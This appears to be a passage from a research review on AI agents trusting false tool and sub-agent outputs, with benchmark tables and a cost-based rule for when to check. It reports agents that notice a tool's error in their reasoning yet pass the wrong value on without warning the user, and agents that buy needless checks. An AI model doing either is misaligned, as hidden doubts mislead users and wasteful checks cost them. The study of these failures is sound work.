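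| GPT-5.4 mini | 72.0% | 66.0% | 23.9% | 19.1% | 48.8% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 83.4% | 76.4% | 40.5% | 31.3% | 60.4% | 60.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.2% | 69.6% | 28.6% | 14.4% | 58.0% | 59.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 81.4% | 74.9% | 54.9% | 33.0% | 54.6% | 55.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 61.4% | 49.5% | 49.0% | 33.8% | 48.4% | 42.8% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.7% | 59.1% | 49.9% | 37.3% | 4.9% | 4.7% |
| **Average** | **68.0%** | **56.4%** | **40.1%** | **26.8%** | **35.5%** | **33.5%** |

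No model resisted false values from all three tools. Muse Glimmer almost never repeated a wrong calculation but repeated about two-thirds of the false search answers. GPT-5.4 nano solved 93.6% of the arithmetic problems without a tool but repeated the tool's wrong number 60% of the time on those problems.

Agents were more likely to reject errors that were easy to spot. In the search test, they adopted 36.9% of the invented answers and 12.6% of the unrelated ones. In the code test, they adopted 56.3% of the wrong numbers that kept the correct sign and 14.7% of those with the sign reversed. They adopted 13.0% of the wrong sums but 57.1% of the wrong logarithms, which are harder to estimate without a tool.

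The sub-agent figures probably understate how much agents trusted the summaries, because an agent that shortens a summary may drop the false claim by chance. When six of the models received correct summaries, only 68.1% of their final versions contained the true main claim. When they received altered summaries, 39.0% contained the false claim.

Agents accepted false claims much more often in a test where they could not leave the claim out. Seven models answered multiple-choice questions about long documents, using a report of eight to ten sentences from a sub-agent that had the full text. With correct reports, they chose the right option 99.2% of the time. When the researchers changed one decisive sentence, the models chose the false option in 94.7% of cases, and the override rate was 91.9%.

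That override rate is weak evidence that the agents abandoned answers they knew. Without a report, they answered 40.3% of the questions correctly, and guessing among four options would give 25%. If they guessed at random whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew only about 20% of the answers. So some of the overridden answers were probably lucky guesses.

Yang and colleagues also gave 90 of the search questions to four stronger models:

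| Model | Correct without search | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73.3% | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58.9% | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.6% | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 70.0% | 48.9% | 34.9% |

These rates are less precise than those for the 14 models. The researchers asked each question only once without the tool, so a lucky guess counted as a correct answer. For Claude Sonnet 5, the 95% confidence interval for the override rate runs from 14% to 55%. The results do show that the problem was not limited to small or cheap models, but they don't cover models released since.

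Errors from several tools can combine. On 54 tasks that required a literary fact and then a calculation, six models got more than 98% right when the tools returned correct values. When both tools returned false values, the models got 20% right with search and 26% with a sub-agent.

### Doubts that do not reach the user

An agent can notice a problem with a tool's result and still pass on the wrong value. Yang and colleagues examined the reasoning just before the final answer in runs where the agent had adopted a plausible error. In the code test, Qwen3-30B in thinking mode mentioned a problem with the tool's result in 87.9% of these runs and stated the correct number in 73.0%. For Qwen3-235B in thinking mode, the shares were 96.0% and 64.2%. Stating the correct number is stronger evidence that the agent noticed the error, because the researchers also counted remarks about rounding or formatting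 as mentions of a problem.

In the search test, the same two models mentioned a conflict in 50–59% of the runs and the correct answer in 18–29%. There is less evidence for other models because OpenAI and Google provide only summaries of their models' reasoning, and often none at all. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite adopted the false answer in 519 runs of the search test, but only 43 of them had readable summaries. It mentioned a conflict in 27 of those summaries, and none of the 43 final answers warned the user. With so few summaries, these runs may not be typical.

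In the search and code tests, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated a false value included a warning to the user. Nearly all the search warnings came from Muse Glimmer and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Muse Glimmer included a warning in 53.3% of its search answers, and without that model the overall share falls to 1.5%.

Most models also made more tool calls when the tools returned false results, particularly in the code test, which suggests they treated the results as suspect. Running the same program again didn't help, because the researchers altered the output by the same factor each time. But they altered every number, so an agent could have exposed the fault by running a calculation with an obvious answer, such as 1 + 1.

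*MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in smaller models. It examined 120 responses that five open models with 7–9 billion parameters gave after a tool returned a wrong answer, and none acknowledged that the tool disagreed with the model's own earlier answer. The models handled obvious tool failures better. Gemma 2 9B declined to answer in 99.5% of cases after an error message, but kept its own correct answer only 9.2% of the time after the tool returned a plausible wrong one.

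### When a misleading tool is worse than none

Adoption rates do not show whether an agent would have done better with no information from the tool. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. The tool returned correct material in one condition, misleading material in another, and nothing that helped with the task in a third. The agent's instructions, available actions and step limit stayed the same.

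The HotpotQA scores below are F1 scores, which here measure how closely an answer's words match those of the correct answer. The other scores are accuracy scores.

| Test | Model | Correct returns | No information | Misleading returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 11.4 | 0.3 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
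| FEVER fact-checking | Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2% | 67.1% | 11.0% |
| FEVER fact-checking | Llama 3.1 8B | 68.2% | 42.5% | 3.1% |
| School mathematics with a calculator | Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 52% | 14% |

In every row, the agent did worse with misleading returns than with no information. On HotpotQA, the gap was largest for GPT-4o, which could answer many of the questions from memory. A better search system didn't remove the effect. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose to 54.9 when its correct searches returned the best pages, but it still scored only 4.8 with misleading pages.

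In this study's search test, the misleading searches returned paragraphs from the wrong pages, with no planted answer for the agent to repeat, so the results do not show that agents adopted false answers. GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its eight permitted steps, so it may often have kept searching until it ran out of steps instead of falling back on what it knew. The calculator test is closer to the work of Yang and colleagues, because the tool returned specific wrong numbers, usually off by about 10%.

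A single bad result did much less damage. When only the first search was misleading and later ones worked normally, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1, well above its score with no information. An agent that can consult other sources may therefore recover from one wrong reply, but it is at greater risk if every later query goes to the same faulty service.

Qwen2.5-7B failed more often when it wrote a longer first step with more expressions of uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an agent can express doubt and still follow misleading evidence.

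Rejecting bad evidence helps only if the agent has something better to use. The researchers added a check that repeated each query and discarded results that didn't match. When 70% of the results were misleading, the check raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate by 27 points on questions the model could answer from memory. On questions it couldn't answer from memory, the rate fell by one point, which could be chance. For Llama 3.1 8B, the check lowered the overall score.

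All the models in this study are small or date from 2024, and GPT-4o answered only 100 questions. Comparing answers with and without a service's information is still useful for any agent, because it can show when the service does more harm than good.

### Do stronger models defer more?

In the tests by Yang and colleagues, larger models generally adopted fewer false values. Their table compares a larger and a smaller model from the same family, for five such pairs and three tools, and the larger model had the lower adoption rate in 13 of the 15 comparisons. Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, seem to have found the opposite.

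Wang and Vemuri asked agents to sort research papers into 40 subject classes. The tool was a *graph neural network*, a model trained to classify papers from their text and the citations between them. It was often wrong, though no one had planted errors in it. The agent's answer matched the tool's 60% of the time with Qwen2.5-1.5B, 97% with the 3B model and 98% with the 7B model. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, could barely use the tool.

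Agreeing with this tool so often was mostly sensible, because it was more accurate than the 7B model without a tool. When most of the papers linked to a paper shared its subject, the tool classified 71% of papers correctly, compared with 42% for the model. When few of the linked papers shared the subject, the figures were 30% and 16%. The 1.5B model disagreed with the tool more often, which made it less accurate than the tool.

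Wang and Vemuri argue that the 7B agent ignored better options. When most linked papers shared a subject, an agent that looked up the subjects of those papers was right 81% of the time, ten percentage points more than the tool. But only that separate agent had the lookup, so the agent with the neural network could not have used it. Their estimate of how much deference hurt performance also assumes always choosing the best of several agents' answers for each paper, which requires knowing the correct class.

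The checks the agent skipped are better evidence of excessive trust. The tool could also return a score designed to indicate when its classification was likely to be wrong. In 83% of cases, the 7B agent called the tool only once, to get the classification, and never asked for the score.

The two studies therefore measure different things, and the same model could improve in both ways. It could agree with a tool more often because it has learned to follow a source that is usually better than its own judgement, and adopt fewer planted errors because it knows enough to recognise them.

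The evidence for a general rise in deference with model size is also narrow. Nearly all of the increase came between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, whereas the smallest model Yang and colleagues tested had 12 billion. The agent was instructed to consult the tool before answering. Of two 7B models from other families, Mistral agreed with the tool only 53% of the time and OLMo 2 only 60%.

Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Delegation Danger Band*, show how both patterns can appear in the same models. They gave sub-agents enough facts to solve a task, plus notes from the parent agent. One note gave the current, correct conclusion, and eight copies of another gave an outdated one. Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters chose the outdated conclusion 44% and 38% of the time, while those with 4 and 8 billion did so 2% and 1% of the time.

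When the researchers removed the correct note, the larger models lost their advantage. The four models chose the outdated conclusion in 69%, 97%, 90% and 94% of cases, in order of size. The 4B and 8B models could solve more than 80% of the tasks from the facts alone, and they still had those facts. In these tests, at least, the larger models were better at choosing between two conclusions, but no better at questioning a conclusion when it was the only one they were given.

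### When deferring is sensible

Deferring to a usually reliable service makes sense for facts an agent does not know, and many of the search questions asked for such facts. The six models that Yang and colleagues studied most closely answered about 53% of the questions correctly without search and 94% with correct search results. An agent that always followed the search would do better than one that always ignored it, unless more than about 44% of the results were false. In the experiment, the researchers planted a false answer in every set of results without warning the agents.

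The override rate partly answers this objection, because it excludes questions the model could not answer. Ignorance does explain part of the adoption rate, though. The search averages imply that models adopted roughly 80% of the false answers to questions they could not answer alone, compared with 56% for questions they could.

But the override rate uses hindsight to select questions that the model answered correctly, and the model may not know which ones those are. Suppose an agent's own answers are right 70% of the time, a search service is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. The service alone is right in 0.95 × 0.3 = 28.5% of cases, and the agent alone in 0.05 × 0.7 = 3.5%. So when only one of them is right, it is the service 89% of the time. An agent that could not tell its reliable answers from its unreliable ones should therefore follow the service whenever they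 disagree, which would give it an override rate of 100%.

But an agent with good reason to be 99% sure of its answer would be right in about 84% of the disagreements and should usually keep its answer. Switching to the tool's answer shows excessive trust only when the agent had better grounds for its own. Answering correctly in two of three attempts shows that an answer is fairly stable, but not that the agent had such grounds.

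Some of this deference is still hard to defend. The override rate was almost the same for facts that never change (53.9%) as for fast-changing ones (56.1%). If agents deferred because their memory might be out of date, they should have resisted more on the facts that never change. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading the altered results. The override rate was 6.6% even for unrelated answers that could not be right, such as "11" for the name of a chancellor.

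The code test also provides strong evidence, because a model can check arithmetic by working it out. Six models adopted 40.2% of the wrong numbers when the tool supplied them, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same numbers. However, agents were told to use the tool in the first version and to solve the problem themselves in the second, so some of the difference may come from following instructions.

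A similar contrast appears when a user pushes a model towards a wrong answer. According to *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), models gave in during 3.5% of conversations about difficult puzzles that they could reliably solve, and 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they could not. Two models that used their maximum reasoning never adopted the wrong answer. Being able to work out the answer seems to protect a model from user pressure, but in the code test it often failed to protect agents from a tool's wrong answers.

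Varlamov and colleagues tested whether models distinguish good tool answers from bad ones. They asked each model 542 questions without a tool, then asked again with a tool answer they knew to be right or wrong. Four instruction-trained models mostly followed the tool whether or not it was right. These models followed it in 86–93% of cases when only the tool was right, and repeated its answer in 78–86% of cases when both were wrong. When only the model was right, it kept its answer in 7–17% of cases. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, did so in only 21%.

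The exact rates depend on the set-up. Slightly rewording the instructions caused a 7–15 point change in the share of correct answers that a model kept. When its own answer and the outside answer were both wrong, Qwen2.5-7B repeated the outside one 35 points less often if it came as a passage of text instead of a tool result. A developer therefore has to measure an agent's override rate with the agent's own instructions and tools instead of relying on published figures.

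Even given the override rate, the search test is open to the objection that agents had little evidence to judge by. Each set of results contained the false answer and not the correct one, though some results were unrelated to the question and left unchanged. Further searches returned more of the same, so an agent could only rely on its memory or decline to answer. On the web, a wrong page usually appears alongside others that contradict it.

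Two benchmarks suggest that false sources can mislead agents even when the true evidence is available. In each of the 100 research tasks in *DRNoise* (2026), two chains of records lead to the right answer and one false document directly states a different one. Agents often found the true records but accepted the false document's answer without checking it against them. In *The Synthetic Web* (2026), one false but plausible article at the top of the search results sharply reduced the accuracy of six frontier models. The models did little extra searching, although accurate pages were freely available.

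An agent may follow a service because the service is usually right, but that does not justify hiding that the agent's own answer was different. If the purchasing agent remembered that a certificate was issued in May and the service returned June, reporting the conflict in one sentence would give the buyer a reason to check the register.

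## When is checking worth its cost, and do agents judge it well?

If the purchasing agent reports that its own memory disagrees with an answer service, someone still has to decide whether to open the register. That takes time, and the check can itself go wrong. The agent might open the entry of a company with a similar name and turn away a qualified supplier. Six quantities determine whether the check is worth making:

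| Quantity | Symbol | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is wrong | *q* | 0.1 |
| Chance that the check catches a wrong answer | *d* | 0.8 |
| Chance that the check rejects a right answer (the false-alarm rate) | *f* | 0.05 |
| Loss that the agent avoids by rejecting a wrong answer | *L* | $50 |
| Cost of rejecting a right answer | *M* | $5 |
| Cost of the check | *c* | $1 |

### The checking rule

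If the agent accepts the answer without checking, its expected loss is *qL*. If it checks, it pays *c*. It then loses *L* only when the answer is wrong and the check misses the mistake, which has a probability of *q*(1 − *d*). It also loses *M* when the answer is right and the check rejects it, which has a probability of (1 − *q*)*f*. Checking is cheaper than accepting when:

*c* + *q*(1 − *d*)*L* + (1 − *q*)*fM* < *qL*

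Rearranging this gives the checking rule:

*qdL* − (1 − *q*)*fM* > *c*

In the example, the left side is 0.1 × 0.8 × 50 − 0.9 × 0.05 × 5, or about $3.78. That exceeds the $1 cost of checking, so the agent should check. For a small sample order with a possible loss of $10, the left side is only $0.58, so the agent should accept the answer without checking. Checking breaks even at a possible loss of about $15.

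The rule compares checking only with accepting, but the agent can also reject the answer unchecked and look for another supplier. Rejecting costs $5 if the answer was right, or $4.50 on average. The table gives the expected cost of each choice.

| Possible loss *L* | Accept | Check | Reject | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $1.00 | $1.43 | $4.50 | Accept |
| $50 | $5.00 | $2.23 | $4.50 | Check |
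| $200 | $20.00 | $5.23 | $4.50 | Reject |

At $200, the mistakes the check misses are so expensive that the agent does better to drop the supplier without checking. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this pattern can arise whenever a check is imperfect. As the possible harm grows, the best choice can change from going ahead, to checking, to declining without a check.

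One example is a delivery address that an agent stored sixty days ago with a recorded confidence of 0.72. The agent can use the address unchecked to send some printed documents, but should confirm it before sending something valuable. The address is equally likely to be wrong in both cases, so the agent could not use a score for the address alone to decide when to check.

### Checks that cannot change the decision

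With the example's rates, the check passes 87.5% of answers, of which 2.3% are wrong. It rejects the other 12.5%, of which 64% are wrong. Across both groups, 10% of answers are still wrong, the same as before the check. If the agent places the order whatever the result, its expected loss from wrong answers is unchanged and it has spent $1 on the check. The check helps only because the agent can act differently when an answer is rejected.

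This also limits when a check can be useful. If the possible loss is below about $2.80, the agent should place the order even after a failed check, because a 64% chance of that loss costs less on average than a 36% chance of wrongly rejecting the supplier. If the possible loss is above about $214, the agent should reject the supplier even after a successful check. Between these amounts the result can change the decision, but the check is worth its $1 cost only when the possible loss is between about $15 and $164.

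Free evidence never makes a decision worse on average if the agent uses it well. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces this result from I. J. Good's 1967 proof back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. The checking rule can still give a negative value because it assumes that the agent obeys every alarm, including those it would do better to ignore. For a possible loss of $2, the left side of the rule is about −$0.07.

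Wang and colleagues built a gate that applies this reasoning before an agent acts on its stored information. They tested it in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for agents that use tools. Checking everything used an average of 1.98 cost units per case and led to success in 74.6% of tasks, compared with 1.22 units and 73.9% for the gate. The rate of harm fell from 28.0% to 7.0% with the gate, but much of that improvement probably came from acting less often. The gate allowed 44% of proposed actions, compared with 63% when the agent checked everything.

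An agent can use the same principle to decide when to ask its user a question. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), agents weighed the expected benefit of a question against the effort it would require of the user. In tests that included medical diagnosis and flight booking, this method matched or beat confidence thresholds tuned by hand for each task.

### What real checks catch and cost

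In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested a program that inspects shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer, before an agent runs them. On 9,930 commands, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and rejected 10.0% of the valid ones. All the false alarms came from the part that compares a command's options with the tool's help text. The other parts caught half of the errors.

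Which version is better depends on *M*. If one command in ten is invalid, the full program is better as long as wrongly blocking a command does less than about half as much harm as running a bad one. If blocking does more harm than that, the agent should leave out the comparison with the help text, even though it will then miss half of the errors.

False alarms do more damage when errors are rare. In the purchasing example, 64% of the rejected answers are wrong when the service errs 10% of the time, but only 14% are wrong when it errs 1% of the time. At that lower rate, the check is worth its cost only for losses above about $156. For the same reason, *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests citation-checking tools, finds that language models are worth using as checkers only when bad citations are common or people review the flagged ones afterwards. A single call to a model costs cents, roughly a hundred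 times as much as a rule-based program. Running the model as an agent multiplies that cost by two to five without a matching gain.

Checking a text can cost far more than generating it. *VEX-Bench* (2026) estimates that fact-checking an article written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.4 cost 17 to 18 cents, about 13 times as much as generating it. For two cheaper models, the ratio was above 100. Web searches made up about two-thirds of the cost. A single certification date should be much cheaper to check than a whole article.

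A check can be worth running even if it costs far more than the answer, because its value depends on the loss it could prevent. With *q* at 0.1, *d* at 0.8 and no false alarms, an 18-cent check pays for itself if a mistake would cost more than about $2.25.

The chance of catching an error also depends on where the error came from. If an answer service misdates a certificate because of a press release, a second service that reads the same press release will almost never catch the mistake, however accurate it usually is. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) studies a related problem, in which a check that uses few resources relies on a tool that may have stopped working properly.

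Suppose an answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, an uncaught error would lose $50, and checks raise no false alarms. A check that relies on a tool costs $1 and catches 80% of errors when the tool works but only 20% when it doesn't, so its net benefit is $3 or $0. An independent check costs $2 and always catches 80%, for a net benefit of $2. The agent should switch to the independent check when it believes the chance that the tool is faulty is more than one in three.

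Knowing whether the tool is working is valuable only if it could change what the agent does. If the independent check cost $5, the agent could do no better than the cheap check whether or not the tool was working, so knowing the tool's state would be worth nothing. Anand and Singh tested their results only in simulations with invented costs and error rates.

### What a clean record shows

An agent needs an estimate of *q* to use the rule, and the obvious source is the service's record. Suppose the agent has checked 20 certification dates from the service against the register and found no mistakes. If the service's true error rate is *e* and its errors are independent, the chance of finding no mistakes is (1 − *e*)²⁰, which is still about 5% when *e* is 14%.

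*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the general formula. After *n* trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). This is 13.9% for 20 answers, 3.0% for 100 and 1.0% for 300. Carter and Woolson wrote about small medical trials and warned against concluding that a treatment is harmless just because a few patients had no ill effects.

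For the $50 order, checking is worth its cost only if the service errs more than about 3.1% of the time. An agent would need 95 faultless answers to establish with 95% confidence that the error rate is below that. An agent that only wants the lowest average cost can stop checking sooner. If it starts by treating every error rate as equally likely, its expected rate after *n* faultless answers is 1/(*n* + 2), which is 4.5% after 20 answers and falls below 3.1% after 31.

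The record includes only answers the agent has checked. Twenty orders without a complaint are weaker evidence, because people may not have noticed a wrong date yet. The record may also not apply to other kinds of questions, and a provider can change the model without notice, so the agent should note the date and topic of each check.

One scenario in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang's benchmark, shows how to reason about both limits. A partner does three jobs, the first and last of type X and the second of type Y. It starts with a 70% chance of being good at each type, independently. It succeeds 90% of the time at a type it is good at and 30% of the time otherwise. After the first job, a software change has a 40% chance of resetting its ability at X, with good and bad then equally likely.

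If the partner succeeds at the first job, the chance that it is good at X rises from 70% to 87.5%. The possible reset lowers this to 72.5%, which gives the partner a 73.5% chance of succeeding at the last job. Failure at the last job loses 12 units, so relying on the partner has an expected loss of 3.18 units, slightly less than the 3.5 units a guaranteed backup takes. If the partner fails at the first job, the expected loss from relying on it again is 5.88 units, so the backup is better. The result of the Y job should not affect the choice.

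### Scenarios with a computable best choice

The benchmark has 324 such scenarios, each with three decisions. Every prompt states how reliable the partners are, how their reliability can change, and what each action and failure costs. Chu and Huang could therefore calculate the best choice at every point, including after an earlier mistake. The seven models they tested chose the best action in 80.9% to 99.0% of decisions.

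In 74 of the scenarios, the model could pay to test one of two partners before the work began, and one of the partners might later be replaced. Skipping the test was best in 32 scenarios and testing was best in 42.

| Model | Best decisions | Needless tests (of 32) | Needless tests with no possible benefit | Useful tests skipped (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.2% | 26 | 15 | 0 |
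| GPT-6 Luna | 91.0% | 13 | 6 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.1% | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0% | 29 | 18 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 81.0% | 14 | 8 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 21 | 12 | 8 |

Together, the models bought a test in 108 (48%) of the cases where skipping it was best, and skipped a test in only 7% of the cases where testing was best. Of the 108 needless tests, 61 had no expected benefit even before the fee, because the result could not lead to a better decision. The other 47 had some expected benefit, but less than the fee. In one scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced expected later costs by only 0.046.

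In 107 of the 108 cases, the models sensibly tested the partner that would stay, so the result would remain relevant, but they should not have bought a test at all. The scores for Qwen and DeepSeek also include replies that the scoring program could not read. Each of these counted as a wrong decision and ended the scenario.

Models also overreacted to evidence. In one scenario, the best choice was to keep the standard contract after a partner succeeded and switch to one that rewards good performance after a partner failed. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 instead chose the performance contract after a success and an even more expensive guaranteed contract after a failure. They were right to choose more protection after a failure than after a success, but they paid for too much in both cases.

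The checking rule leaves out one benefit that several models also did not account for. A choice that costs slightly more now can reveal which partner to rely on later. In one scenario, reserving the routes suggested by two advisers cost 1.837 units in the first round, compared with 1.860 for following one adviser. But the team would then learn only whether at least one route had worked. Following one adviser showed whether that adviser was right and reduced the expected cost over three rounds from 9.28 to 8.68.

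In 15 scenarios of this kind, GPT-5.6 Sol always made the better long-term choice, Claude Sonnet 5 did so once and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. But when the same sort of information was offered as a paid audit in seven of these situations, Sonnet correctly bought it every time. Since Sonnet also bought 29 of the 32 needless tests, it may buy whatever the prompt presents as a test. A high score on cases where checking is best therefore doesn't show that a model is good at judging when to check.

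The models ran each scenario once, so the results do not show how much their choices vary from run to run. The scenarios are also simpler than ordinary work because the models do not have to estimate anything. In practice, a purchasing agent would have to estimate how often the service errs and how much a late order would cost.

### A game in which checking costs a coin

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) uses a different kind of test, in which agents must learn a partner's reliability from experience. It measures trust by how much less a model pays for checks once it has a history with its teammates. Four agents are locked in a room, and each holds one arithmetic puzzle. They escape if one of them volunteers a password made of all four answers.

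In each round, an agent can do nothing, volunteer a password, or pay one of its four coins to see a teammate's puzzle and solve it too. A wrong password kills the agent that volunteers it. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random. An agent's score is the number of coins it has left if it escapes, and zero otherwise.

Three of the four agents ran on copies of the model being tested. The fourth followed a script that set when it gave wrong answers. The other agents could not see its answers directly, so they had to infer its mistakes from conflicting solutions or failed passwords. Chen compared each model with the same model without memory of earlier games.

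| Model | Checks per game, no memory | Checks per game, with memory and a reliable partner | Change | Average score with a reliable partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | −85% | 3.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | −76% | 3.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | −73% | 3.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | −58% | 3.08 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | −41% | 3.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | −8% | 0.86 |

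Four of the six models cut their checking by roughly 60–85% when the partner was always right. The paper is inconsistent about whether the smaller drop for GPT-5.4 mini is statistically significant. That model still had the third-highest score, because it made few checks to begin with. So a high score with a reliable partner shows that a model made few checks, but not necessarily that it learned to trust the partner.

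When the partner failed twice after three good games, the two Claude models checked more again, with Opus averaging 2.51 checks per game and Sonnet 2.87. After a failure in the very first game, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed more of their checks at the partner that had failed. For GPT-5.1, that partner's share of checks rose from 7% to 48%. The Claude models kept dividing their checks about evenly among all four puzzles.

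The timing of the failures mattered as well as their number. When the unreliable partner failed in the first two games, Sonnet aimed 57% of its later checks at that partner and Opus 53%. When the two failures came in games one and five, the shares were 24% and 37%. The second pair of averages includes three games in which the partner had failed only once, but that is probably too few to explain the whole difference. Clustered failures changed which partners these models checked but barely changed the total number of checks.

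An agent that only counted errors would treat two failures in a row the same as two scattered ones. Chen suggests that the models carry a short story about each partner from game to game, and that consecutive failures better fit the story of an unreliable partner. A purchasing agent with this habit could remain suspicious of a service long after a two-day fault, yet overlook a service that keeps making occasional mistakes.

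Gemini 2.5 Flash's results suggest that never trusting anyone can be harmful. In games where the partner sometimes failed, its agents survived 44% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-5.1. Of its agents' deaths, 99% came when nobody had volunteered, and only 1% followed a wrong password. Excessive checking is only associated with these deaths, though. The model volunteered about half as often as GPT-5.1, and it may have been reluctant to act for reasons unrelated to trust.

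The scores also depend on the game's rules, under which delay leads to death. An agent loses much less by making one more check if an order can wait until tomorrow. Chen also did not calculate the best possible strategy, so the results show that the models checked less when a partner had a good record, but not whether they reduced their checking by the right amount. Each model played only five series of games with the reliable partner and ten for each pattern of failures.

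### Why agents check in games and accept false tool results

Agents checked too much in these experiments, which seems to conflict with how readily they accept false values from tools. Claude Sonnet 5 bought a needless test in 29 of 32 scenarios, but it repeated roughly half of the planted false answers in the search experiment by Yang and colleagues. GPT-5.4 mini made about two checks per game even without memory of its teammates, yet it repeated 72% of the false search answers.

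The contrast shows that a general unwillingness to check does not explain why these models accept false results. It cannot show what does, because the tasks differ in many ways. In the games, the agent sees a check listed among its available actions, with a price, and knows the penalty for a mistake. It is also told that partners can fail, or finds this out over several rounds. An agent that uses a search tool normally receives none of this information. Paid tests in the games were also informative, whereas further searches in the experiment by Yang and colleagues returned more false results.

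A better way to isolate the effect of stated reliability is to add it to a task and change nothing else. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-8B, on finding a prize in one of three boxes. Each time the model looked inside a box, the prize shrank to a known fraction of its value. The best policy is to guess as soon as the most likely box has a probability above that fraction. When that probability is 60%, for example, the model should look first if the prize keeps 80% of its value and guess at once if it keeps only 50%.

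The model followed the best policy in 94% of games when the prompt gave the probability for each box, and in 23% when it didn't. Much of that gap was unavoidable, because the model could not work out the best policy without the probabilities. Even with them, it followed the best policy in only 20% of games when it did not write out its reasoning before acting.

The benefit was much smaller in a more realistic task, where the same model had to decide whether to answer a factual question from memory or look it up first for a penalty. Ding and colleagues gave the model a corrected estimate of its chance of being right, based on its stated confidence and past accuracy. Its average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose only from 0.283 to 0.293. Always looking up the answer would have earned 0.213.

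Chu and Huang also gave models the exact probabilities in 24 scenarios, although the models could already have calculated them from the rules. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six decisions but got five others wrong that it had previously got right. For GPT-6 Luna, the figures were four and three. Giving an agent numbers it lacks can help a great deal, but it can still choose badly with all the numbers it needs.

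The most direct evidence about tools comes from Yang and colleagues, who labeled false search results with reliability ratings and instructed models to take the ratings into account. Six models repeated an average of 75.4% of the false answers without labels, 70.3% when the results were labeled as having low reliability, and 74.9% when they were labeled as having high reliability. With numerical scores, the models repeated 71.5% at a reliability of 0.10 and 73.7% at 0.95, a difference of about two percentage points.

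These effects are small, so agents probably have other reasons for accepting false results besides not being told that the tool is unreliable. But a label supplies only one of the quantities in the checking rule. The search experiment set no penalty for a wrong answer and offered no better source to consult. When a model could not answer from memory, repeating a doubtful result may have seemed better than giving no answer.

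A stronger test would give agents an ordinary search task with a stated error rate, a stated cost for mistakes and a paid check that works, then remove these one at a time. None of these studies did that. Meanwhile, a company could do part of the calculation outside the model. It could estimate *q* from dates it has already compared with the register, and have ordinary software require a register check for any order whose possible loss is above the break-even amount.

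## How can agents be taught to verify?

Software can force a purchasing agent to open the certification register before a large order, but the agent still has to find the right entry, read it correctly and act on it. For smaller orders, it may also have to decide what to check. Seven habits cover the main ways another AI's answer can go wrong, though each leaves a gap.

| Habit | Failure it catches | Failure it misses |
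|---|---|---|
| Open the cited page | A dead or invented link | A real page that does not support the claim |
| Compare the claim with the passage | A claim that goes beyond its source | A source that is itself wrong |
| Trace repeated claims to their origin | Several pages that copy one guess | A copy that does not name its source |
| Seek an independent record | A mistake in the first source | A mistake that both records share |
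| Recompute with a deterministic tool | Faulty arithmetic or date counting | A wrong number put into the calculation |
| Pass on doubts and sources | A later agent treating a guess as fact | A mistake that nobody suspected |
| Abstain or ask a person | An action on evidence that does not settle the matter | A wrong answer that the agent is sure of |

Suppose the answer service replies "June 2024" and cites the press release. The agent opens the link, which works, but finds no date of issue in the text, so the reply lacks support. A second service also gives June 2024 and cites a trade news site. The agent traces that article to the same press release and counts the two replies as one.

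The agent then looks for an independent record. In the register, the certificate is dated 12 May 2024, lasts three years and covers only the northern plant. A date program adds three years and shows that the certificate will expire before delivery. If the agent had given the program the June date, the program would have returned June 2027 and the order would have gone through.

The agent records the register's date with a link and notes that two services gave June, so that the next agent doesn't have to repeat the work. Instead of placing the order, it asks the buyer whether the supplier plans to renew. It could have gone straight to the register after the second step, because under the checking rule an agent should skip any check that costs more than it is likely to save.

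### Instructions to check

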